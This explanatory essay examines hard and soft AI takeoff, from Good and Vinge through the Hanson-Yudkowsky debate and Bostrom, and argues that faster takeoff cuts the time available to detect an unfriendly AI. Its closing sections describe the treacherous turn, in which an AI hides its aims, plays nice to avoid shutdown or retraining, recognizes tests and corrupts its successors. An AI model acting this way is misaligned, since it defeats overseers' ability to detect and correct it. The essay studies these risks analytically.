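# Hard and soft AI takeoff, and how speed affects the chance of detecting unfriendly AI in time

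## What hard and soft takeoff mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far more capable than all of humanity. People have argued since the 1960s over how long it would last. In a soft takeoff, it lasts years or decades, and weaker AI changes the world in the meantime. In a hard takeoff, it lasts minutes to months, and most people who expect a hard takeoff think it would happen within a single project. The wiki of LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of the argument, gives nearly the same definitions and a slang word for a hard takeoff, "foom".

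The length of a takeoff matters because the resulting AI might be unfriendly, meaning that its aims conflict with human interests, whether or not it shows this. The term dates from the time of *Creating Friendly AI*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and researchers now mostly say "misaligned". An AI can be unfriendly without malice if it pursues something people would not want and would push them aside to get it. People might still correct such an AI or switch it off if they notice early enough. Warning time is the time between the first sign that an AI is unfriendly and the point after which nobody can stop it.

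Most arguments for a hard takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Loosely defined, the term also covers many improvements that nobody finds alarming. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Its employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day on searches, about 0.5 percent of their working time, so the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible gain. The feedback could be strong after what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

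Eric Drexler, an engineer who expects AI to come as many separate services, prefers to treat self-improvement as a scale rather than sort AIs into those that improve themselves and those that don't. At one end of the scale, everyone in the world works on a system, and at the other, the system improves itself with almost no outside help. Matthew Barnett describes this view in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the ways people use the word "takeoff".

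### Bostrom's three classes

The best-known classification of takeoffs comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts them by how long a machine takes to get from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, defined as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

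Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration because duration affects how people could respond. During a slow takeoff, governments could react to each development, and engineers could test each somewhat stronger system before building the next. A fast takeoff would leave no time for either, so people would have to rely on preparations they had already made. Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

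Bostrom's classes don't exactly match "hard" and "soft". A four-month takeoff is hard in the usual sense and a four-year takeoff is soft, but he would call both moderate.

According to Barnett's catalogue, some writers would rather measure a takeoff by the work needed to align the systems (to give them aims that people would endorse) than by calendar time, though they admit that this is harder to measure. Tobias Baumann, who defines soft takeoff by how quickly AI's share of economic activity rises, allows for "economic time" and "political time", which adjust for the pace of growth and of social change. These adjustments are reasonable because a year in which laws and institutions change as much as they once did in ten gives people more room to react than an ordinary year. But institutions might not speed up along with the AI, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns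 of challenges that the world would have to handle much faster than its institutions can usually manage. Calendar time is probably still the best starting point for judging how much warning people would have.

### Length, jumps and location

People who predict a hard takeoff usually mean that it will be short, come as a jump, and happen inside one project. A person can believe any of these claims without the others. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* places each claim separately in a diagram of the debate's linked questions.

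Bostrom measures how long a takeoff lasts. To measure jumps in progress, Barnett borrows a method from the researcher Katja Grace. She extends the past trend of some index of progress and asks how many years of progress at the old rate a single advance delivered at once. If an index has risen by one point a year for decades and then one invention adds ten points, the jump is worth ten years. Barnett uses the same idea to define a continuous takeoff, in which powerful AI arrives roughly as the past trend would have led people to expect. He concedes that the answer depends on which period's trend one extends. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so an observer who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth.

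A takeoff can be smooth and still be fast. In an example from a commenter on the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, developers can reach superintelligence just by training larger models. The first AI that can transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Capability rises steadily with computation, and nobody makes a breakthrough. But superintelligence takes only about 3.3 times as much computation as the first transformative AI, and developers get from one to the other in a year.

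They might well need less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), estimates that training computation for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace the gap closes in roughly eight to ten months, so this takeoff is hard by length, even though it has no jump.

A takeoff that keeps accelerating can also be continuous. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of capabilities that double every month, then every week, then every day. The chapter counts this as continuous because someone who knew the pattern could predict each doubling. It judges continuity by how surprising progress is, so a slow takeoff can be discontinuous if unexpected breakthroughs interrupt it.

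Hard and soft takeoff also differ in location, meaning whether one project could outgrow everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, the usual representatives of "soft" and "hard", disagreed about this in their long debate. Yudkowsky pictured a single intelligence that soon exceeded the world's ability to control it, while Hanson thought progress would never be so uneven between projects. But Hanson also thought growth could be fast, and argued that an economy running on emulations of human brains could double in size within months.

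Where power ends up after a takeoff depends partly on what the AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares three cases: one that needs only better software, one that needs better chips, and one that needs the whole industrial base behind the chips. A software-only explosion would concentrate power in whoever owns the AI chips and the algorithms, most likely in the United States. A full industrial explosion would spread power more widely and might heavily involve China and the Gulf states.

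A smooth takeoff can still produce a single winner. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table of what various writers expect, lists scenarios from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which AI has already changed the world and no project suddenly leaps ahead of the others. One project still gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

### Smooth and sharp, slow and fast

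The post behind the training example is a complaint about the phrase "slow takeoff" in the sense that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano popularized. He defines it by how gradually world economic growth speeds up, but a gradual speedup can still lead to extraordinary growth within a few years. According to the textbook chapter, he compares his slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster.

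The post argues that a "slow" takeoff is somewhat more likely to reach superintelligence sooner than a "fast" one. In a slow takeoff, AI helps with AI research from early on and each improvement feeds the next, whereas in a fast one, developers hardly use AI for that research until near the end. Because newcomers who hear "slow" will think that superintelligence is a long way off, the post proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and considers "soft" and "hard" nearly as good. Its main concern is that policymakers, who were just starting to pay attention, might plan for decades that they did not have.

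Several commenters thought the new words had their own problems. One said that "smooth" leaves out what he cared about most, the time between the first AI useful enough to transform things and the first that is far beyond people in general. Another feared that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" all suggest a change steady enough for ordinary people to follow and control, when it could look very abrupt to them. Another suggestion was to replace the paired words with a unit of time, such as "a days-long takeoff" or "a months-long takeoff". That seems safest because, according to one commenter, some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years and others if it lasts more than six months.

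### Speed and starting date

How fast a takeoff goes is also a separate question from when it starts, which writers on AI discuss as "timelines". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines an AI timeline as an expectation about how long it will be before some important event, especially the arrival of human-level AI. Someone could expect human-level AI in two years and superintelligence decades later, or expect no human-level AI before 2060 and then superintelligence within a week of it. The training example fits the second view, since runs of 10³⁴ operations could be a long way off and the takeoff would still be short.

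Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows that people who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about what happens next. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. On what she calls the classic fast view, AI also takes over AI research, and the feedback produces vastly superhuman AI within months. That AI then needs only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback also depends on machines automating the physical side of AI production, so the world takes some years to become unrecognisable. She suspects that many sceptics accept an early date for human-level AI but expect no takeoff. They think AI would speed up research modestly, or merely keep it from slowing down.

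Bostrom classifies takeoffs lasting either months or years as moderate, so Cotra's fast and slow views would both count as moderate. The meanings of these terms have shifted considerably since 2014.

When takeoff starts and how fast it goes are separate questions, but Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect it to start later. If AI adds little to research after it reaches human level, it presumably also adds little before then.

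### The argument about speed, and two kinds of warning

A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first sign that an AI is unfriendly and the point after which nobody can stop it. People need that time to notice the sign, agree on what it means, and act, so a harder takeoff makes them less likely to detect an unfriendly AI in time.

This argument concerns warning that an AI is unfriendly. People also need warning that a takeoff has begun, which requires different evidence. A developer can learn about an AI's aims by catching it lying about its work or sabotaging a safety test, and about speed by seeing it do a fast-growing share of the company's research. Sarma and colleagues consider that share the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. But they caution that companies might need more and more automation just to keep progress at its present pace, so a rising share does not prove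 that a takeoff is coming.

People can see that a takeoff is happening without seeing that the AI is unfriendly, or the reverse. An unfriendly AI might behave well throughout a takeoff that everyone can see. Or its developers might catch it lying, but assume they have years to fix it and wait until the next version.

Warning of a takeoff might also reach only a few people. Sarma and colleagues describe rapid gains inside laboratories while the wider economy changes slowly, so outsiders see little until a company releases something. The companies own the best data, such as internal productivity figures and records of whether people or AI wrote the code. Similarly, in Cotra's fast view, AI abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while physical technology would hardly improve during the software explosion. That smooth climb would give good warning to those who could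 see it, but most people would be watching the physical world.

In the discussion of the post on vocabulary, someone joked that even a takeoff lasting days leaves plenty of time to destroy a company's data centres with missiles. Someone replied that this is true "only if you know the takeoff is happening".

For this reason, another participant in that discussion prefers to define takeoff as the period from when senior government officials realize what is coming to when a group of AI systems working together is capable of taking over the world. Governments could take unprecedented action during that period. Its length depends on the AI, but also on who is in government and how well their institutions can fight an AI that has escaped control.

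## The case for a hard takeoff, 1965 to 2014

People feared machines long before anyone argued that machines might improve suddenly. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines includes Karel Capek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots grow in power and intelligence and kill all but one person. In the 1960s, the mathematician Irving John Good gave a reason to expect rapid improvement.

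### Good and the intelligence explosion

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. (Later writers usually date the paper to 1965.) Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make.

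He added a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But he seems to have worried more about not having the machine than about controlling it, since he wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building one early. Most of the paper is about language, memory and theories of how groups of brain cells represent meaning.

Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out a step he left implicit, that the design process repeats. Good's premises allow this to happen quickly or slowly. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If each generation then needs half as long as the last, any number of generations fit into two years. If each needs twice as long, because better designs get harder to find, the tenth successor alone takes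 512 years.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarize Good as saying that the machines would leave human intelligence behind "quickly". Good's argument doesn't establish this speed, although the word "explosion" suggests it. He also thought someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

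### Vinge and the unexpected arrival

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave a reason to expect a fast takeoff in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the world itself. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials at much higher speeds would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. Vinge thought this might happen "in the blink of an eye" and run "beyond any hope of control".

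He also thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge expected years of warning signs before a takeoff, as automation took over higher and higher levels of work and new ideas spread in months instead of decades. But he thought the event that set off the runaway would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. The world could be unrecognisable a month or two later, or even a day or two later. The signs he listed would warn of a takeoff but give no information about an AI's aims.

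Eric Drexler had suggested that physical confinement or built-in rules would let people examine and use a superhuman AI's results safely. Vinge doubted both methods. He compared a confined AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, the prisoner lives through a year in about thirty seconds of the masters' time, so a sufficiently fast mind could leave people almost no warning time even if it never improved itself. Vinge also expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI clearly less able, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous models.

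Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady growth of computing power, though he reported that experts disagreed widely about how much a mind requires. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this was right, the runaway might never come, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

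He expected the software to be difficult too, with many false starts, so that the first machine minds would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. That would favour a hard takeoff, because developers who found a working program could run it very fast, or in many copies, on computers they already owned.

### Yudkowsky and the atomic pile

Forethought traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's 2001 work, from the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*. He made a broader case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008.

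Yudkowsky (2006) argues that people misjudge AI because they think of intelligence as what separates Einstein from a "village idiot". On a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human, he writes, both men fit inside one small dot. If that is right, an AI that climbs the scale at a steady rate would take a long time to reach the level of the dullest person, but would pass the cleverest soon afterwards. Anyone who waited for AI of roughly human ability before preparing would have little time left. But nobody had such a scale, and a machine might be far above people at one task and far below them at another.

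In the chapter, Yudkowsky separates an AI's ability from its motives. He uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the argument that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. So a hard takeoff doesn't by itself make an AI unfriendly. He feared that researchers would combine working algorithms without deeply understanding the result, and would believe on weak grounds that it was friendly. In his view, not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if people recognize that they don't know, but mistakenly believing that an AI will be friendly leads to catastrophe.

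Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how progress could jump. Enrico Fermi's team built it from layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If *k* is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. At a *k* of 0.9994, a single fission leads to an average of about 1,700 in total (1 divided by 1 − *k*). At 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing until something lowers *k*.

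Fermi calculated that the pile would reach a *k* of 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, he had his team withdraw a control rod in stages. After each early stage, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m., he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing, which it did. At a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, enough for fourteen doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

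Yudkowsky concludes in his chapter that an AI might likewise make a huge jump in intelligence once it passes a threshold of criticality, where each improvement it makes to itself leads on average to more than one further improvement. Below that threshold, the improvements would peter out. Tests on weaker AIs could therefore be misleading, just as the early withdrawals of the reactor's control rod would have misled anyone who extrapolated from them. It could be just as hard to judge an AI's aims from its early behaviour, a danger that Bostrom later named the treacherous turn.

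A process that grows by a factor just above 1 each round is fast only if the rounds are short. Google's negligible gain from quicker searches, a factor of 1.0005, is close to the 1.0006 of Fermi's pile. The pile needs about 1,155 generations of fission to double its output, but a generation averages about a tenth of a second, so doubling takes about two minutes. Google would need almost 1,400 such improvements to double its speed, which would take more than a century at one a month. Applying the comparison to AI requires knowing how long a round of self-improvement lasts as well as how much it yields.

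The pile also shows how little separates a controllable process from an uncontrollable one. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that a *k* about 0.65 percent higher would have brought the pile to "prompt criticality". Some neutrons emerge only after a delay, as fission products decay, and at a *k* of 1.0006 the reaction needs these late neutrons to keep growing. Past prompt criticality, it can grow without them, too fast for anyone to push the rods back in. Fermi knew this and kept *k* below that level. The page concedes that he might have been wrong, since the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test got three times the yield they expected after treating one form of lithium as inert. It adds that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model his pile.

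The pile also differs from a self-improving AI in what sets the multiplication factor, *k*. In the pile, the bricks and control rods set *k*, and the neutrons multiply without changing it. In a self-improving AI, the ability that grows is also the ability that finds the next improvement, so the factor could rise or fall as the AI gets better. Yudkowsky acknowledged part of this in 2008, when he wrote that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so an AI's growth would not be as smooth as the pile's. He still thought one could set the details aside and ask for the AI's average multiplication factor.

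### Hanson's objection

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about hard takeoff five years earlier. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which wants investors to put millions into a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the best improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and suddenly enter the market when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone who doubted it should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

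The nearest real case Robin Hanson knew of a team using its own tools to build better ones was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing the tools of 2008 would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools.

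Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It tends to be small if firms need one another's products, follow shared standards, or can copy what leaks out of a rival. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less unequal outcomes. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily in the later cases, which he took as a good sign for the future.

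Yudkowsky agreed that everything on the list mattered and added some conditions. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. He thought this and the tendency of wins to build on each other explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason AIs should gain more from past wins than human teams with tools do.

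Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the word "unfriendly." Hanson had used it for an innovation that let one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky replied that a mind could be more powerful than every other and still be friendly, provided it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson reworded his post. By either man's account, an AI's aims matter far more if its project pulls well ahead of the others, because nobody else is strong enough to counter bad ones.

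### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky expected a break with history mainly because past progress had left the source of progress almost untouched. The cats that natural selection produced did not redesign it. People invented writing and science but still think with much the same brain as the first farmers. He called this source the "protected" level. Discoveries come faster over time because each opens the way to others, but their source hardly improves. An AI that could rewrite itself down to its machine code would improve the source as well.

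Yudkowsky distrusted forecasts that extend past growth into the age of AI. Hanson had estimated from earlier transitions that the economy might double every month after the next one, and he did not tie the estimate to any particular invention. Yudkowsky thought a doubling time of one month was much too slow for a self-improving AI with advanced nanotechnology, and much too fast for a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. For the drugs, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years.

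One objection is that each equal gain in intelligence might require exponentially more rewriting than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, who had not needed exponentially more time for each gain. He admitted that this was only an analogy. The analogy rests on one lineage, and natural selection searches for improvements very differently from a programmer.

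Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the source of progress matter most, they should line up with the greatest accelerations. He counted five main events in the early fossil record and thought perhaps two fit. More recently, the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans had raised them by far the most. Hanson also could not believe that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. He added that an AI with full power to rewrite itself might have no idea which changes would help.

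Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into what he had said. He argued that farming mattered because it fed many more people, who then invented more, and because surplus crops led to cities, specialists and eventually writing. Hanson's test is evidence against a simple ranking of past inventions, though Hanson conceded that the fossil record is poor. It is weaker evidence against the prediction about AI, because none of the past cases involved anything that could redesign its own mind.

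Yudkowsky had written that economists leave the origin of discoveries to other fields, but he withdrew the claim after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to the economics literature on the subject. Hanson also suggested that many insights help with a few problems, while a few help with many. If so, a single project could gain a lasting lead from one great insight, but it would still need many small ones.

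Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI that improves its own thinking can use the gain to make further improvements, and its growth depends on how much each round yields. If the yield shrinks quickly enough, progress slows however often the AI rewrites itself, but if the yield holds steady or grows, progress can run away. Yudkowsky treated these returns as a set of open questions that had received little attention. He wanted each side to write down the curve it believed in, so that people could check which curves were inconsistent with history. A curve improves on the pile analogy, which has a single fixed factor, because it can show returns changing as the AI gets better.

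### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the following year and put the problem into a short formula:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines optimization power as the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. After crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises as the system gets smarter. Brundage (2015), in a review, judged the book markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject.

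Suppose a system just past crossover has an intelligence score, *I*, of 1 and is initially improving at a rate of one point a year. If its optimization power is proportional to its score and recalcitrance stays constant, its rate of improvement is also proportional to its score (d*I*/d*t* = *I*). The score then grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months and reaching 1,000 after 6.9 years.

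If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power, the two cancel out and the system gains a constant one point a year (d*I*/d*t* = 1). Although it puts ever more effort into improving itself, it takes 999 years to reach 1,000.

Even constant recalcitrance doesn't guarantee a hard takeoff. A system that starts by gaining one point a year would take 6.9 years to go from a score of 1 to 1,000, which usually counts as soft. To get there in about seven months, it would have to start at one point a month. Falling recalcitrance could also produce a hard takeoff. If recalcitrance halves whenever the score doubles, a system that starts at one point a year reaches 1,000 in just under a year, with most of the rise in the last few days. People who watched that system for the first six months would see its score go from 1 to 2.

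In 2014, nobody knew which of these curves was realistic. Intelligence had no agreed unit, so "twice as intelligent" had no exact meaning. No AI did enough AI research to measure how much one improvement contributes to the next, and researchers began trying to estimate the returns from data only later. Hanson's side also had untested premises. Nobody had yet seen companies race to build general AI, so nobody knew whether its main advances would be few or many, or how quickly they would leak to rivals.

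The early writers gave good reasons to think a hard takeoff was possible, but much weaker reasons to think it was likely. Before his reactor went critical, Fermi could calculate the threshold to within a single layer of bricks. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom could do the same for AI, so a developer who relied on their arguments would not have known whether the next system was far below the threshold or just short of it.

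## How speed cuts the time to detect an unfriendly AI

A developer who can't tell how close the next system is to a dangerous threshold has to rely on seeing trouble early enough to stop it. The argument that a faster takeoff makes this harder has four premises:

1. An AI gives recognizable signs of being unfriendly only once its capability has passed some level.
2. At some higher level, nobody can stop it.
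3. After the first sign, people need calendar time to notice it, confirm it, agree on a response and act. This time doesn't shrink as fast as AI progress speeds up.
4. The faster AI progresses, the less calendar time passes between the two levels.

If all four are true, people are less likely to catch an unfriendly AI in time when the takeoff is fast.

The worry about time goes back at least to Yudkowsky (2001), who wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that AIs might improve far past human ability "very quickly by the standards of human timescales", because they could redesign themselves, add computing power and run on transistors, which switch much faster than neurons fire. He therefore ruled out safety methods that depend on an AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, which might work well at first and then fail completely. He also advised designers to assume that nobody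 could constrain an AI by force.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared AI to Fermi's nuclear pile. Physicists took years to build the first pile, but events inside it then ran at the speed of nuclear reactions. He argued that slow progress in AI research is likewise no evidence that a finished AI will be slow. In his worst case, an unfriendly AI would win before people finished thinking that they ought to do something. He concluded that no safety method should assume that programmers can monitor an AI or rewrite it against its will. In his view, the one indispensable protection was an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone.

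In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the argument in roughly its present form, sorting takeoffs by how much time they leave for a response. The book also contains the best reason to doubt that extra time would help.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI first shows signs of being unfriendly at one level of capability, and that nobody can stop it at a second level. At the ordinary pace of progress, AI takes four years (48 months) to get from the first level to the second. People need six months to respond. If progress runs *s* times as fast as usual, the warning time is 48 ÷ *s* months.

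| Pace of AI progress | Warning time | After a six-month response | New models in that time, at one every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48 months | 42 months to spare | 12 |
| 2 times | 24 months | 18 months to spare | 6 |
| 10 times | about 5 months | about 1 month too late | 1 |
| 50 times | about 1 month | about 5 months too late | 0 or 1 |

People respond in time at any pace up to eight times the ordinary one. Doubling the pace shortens their warning by two years but still leaves them enough time, whereas going from seven times the ordinary pace to nine makes their response too late. In reality, nobody knows how far apart the levels are or how long a response would take, so spare time is useful mainly in case the estimates are wrong.

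Warning time depends only on the pace between the two levels, so a speedup after the AI is already unstoppable does not shorten it. But the average pace can be misleading. Suppose progress runs at the ordinary pace for the first half of the distance and at 50 times that pace for the second half. The warning time is two years and two weeks, which is plenty for people who act on the first sign, but people who wait until the halfway point, expecting another two years, have only two weeks left.

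Speed also reduces how much people can learn from each model. If a new model comes out every four months and progress is ten times faster than usual, each model is 40 months of ordinary progress ahead of the last. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm moderately powerful AIs do. Companies could release models more often to keep the jumps small, but outsiders would then have less time to study each one.

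Safety tests would go out of date for the same reason. If AI progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, then by the end of a three-month test the newest AI would be two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead of the one being tested. Developers in a hurry would probably hand more of the checking to AIs, whose aims might be in doubt. Ord adds that if an unfriendly AI does the research that produces its successors, it could deliberately corrupt all of them.

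### The treacherous turn

The table assumes that an unfriendly AI gives visible signs of its aims. An AI that hides its aims well gives none, however fast or slow the takeoff is. It behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, imagines how even careful people could mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the software's poor judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a self-improving AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence rises.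 The researchers release it, but the pattern they relied on doesn't hold for strong systems, and the results are fatal.

The turn happens in stages. The AI begins with an aim that people wouldn't want and too little power to pursue it against them. To solve problems, it has to model its environment. MIRI (2014), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, pointed out that this environment includes its programmers. The AI's success depends largely on what they believe and want. At some point the AI can predict that they would switch it off or retrain it if they understood its aim. It can't achieve anything while it is off, so, according to *AI risk, new executive summary*, it must "lie and play nice to get anywhere". People see the good behaviour and give the AI more computing power and less supervision. Eventually it is strong enough to get its way openly and has no further reason to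 behave.

That last stage involves two abilities, which an AI might acquire at different times. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, lists them as taking things by force and resisting attempts to shut the AI down or change its goals. Before an AI can use force, cooperation may be the best way to get what it wants. It could then behave well without lying, so a lie detector for AIs would find nothing wrong.

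An AI doesn't need to care about its own survival to mislead its programmers. Bostrom suggests that it might accept being shut down if it expected them to give its successor a similar goal. It could even malfunction in an interesting way that leads them to a reassuring but false conclusion, so that they trust the next system more.

An AI might also have no hidden plan until late. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and makes money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Before then, even a perfect reading of its thoughts would have shown no such plan. If the AI can't yet overcome resistance, it has to conceal the plan until it can. People could in principle discover the plan during that period,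 which is longer in a slower takeoff.

The treacherous turn can make good behaviour worthless as evidence, because a friendly AI and an unfriendly one that hides perfectly pass the same tests. Someone who starts out 20 percent sure that an AI is unfriendly and hiding it perfectly should still be 20 percent sure after it passes a thousand tests. Tests are informative if the hiding is imperfect. If an unfriendly AI would slip in one test out of a hundred, and the slips are independent, a thousand clean tests reduce the 20 percent to about 0.001 percent. The tests are much less reassuring if the AI can recognize them as tests.

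### Weaker AIs that hide badly

Deceiving people consistently is hard, so an AI would probably be bad at it at first. A slower takeoff gives people more time with AIs that have the wrong aims but can't yet hide them well. Such an AI might cause a warning shot, a visible but survivable failure. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls an early exposure a "sordid stumble". He disagrees with Bostrom partly about how long an AI would stay clumsy and how obvious its aims would be. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a gradual takeoff would let people test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments, so they wouldn't have to get everything right beforehand.

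Suppose the clumsy AI in the worked example has a 10 percent chance each month of revealing itself. People still need six months to respond, so it has to reveal itself before the last six months. At the ordinary pace, that leaves 42 months, and the chance of detecting it in time is 99 percent. At twice the pace, that leaves 18 months, and the chance falls to 85 percent. At ten times the pace, no sign can come early enough. Doubling the pace made no difference when the first sign was certain to appear at the lower level, but here it raises the chance of missing the AI until too late from about 1 percent to 15 percent.

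However, the chance of a slip might depend on how much work AIs do rather than on how many months pass. If millions of copies were working during a fast takeoff, they could make many slips in a month. People would then have more evidence but no more time to act on it.

Studying weaker AIs helps only if their faults resemble those of the stronger ones. The AI with the happy sponsor, for example, had no plan to reveal while it was weak. People also have to interpret the slip correctly. In Bostrom's story the early accidents really were errors of judgement, and a public used to such errors could easily mistake a sign of bad aims for another one. Developers could make things worse by training the AI until the visible misbehaviour stops, because this might only teach it to hide better.

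AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that people noticed, so they don't yet conceal misbehavior perfectly. This is a good reason to expect some warning in a soft takeoff, but it doesn't guarantee that people will see the worst fault early.

### How much time people need

Six months could be too long or too short. Engineers would have to reproduce the behaviour, rule out an ordinary bug, and then convince people with money and careers at stake. Bostrom lists the obstacles a lone critic would face just before the AI leaves its sandbox: a history of false alarms, a long record of improving safety, powerful industries, and researchers excited by success after decades of work. Excellent test results would make the critic's case even harder to argue. Yudkowsky thought that safety strategies that depend on persuading most of society might work if there were decades to spare.

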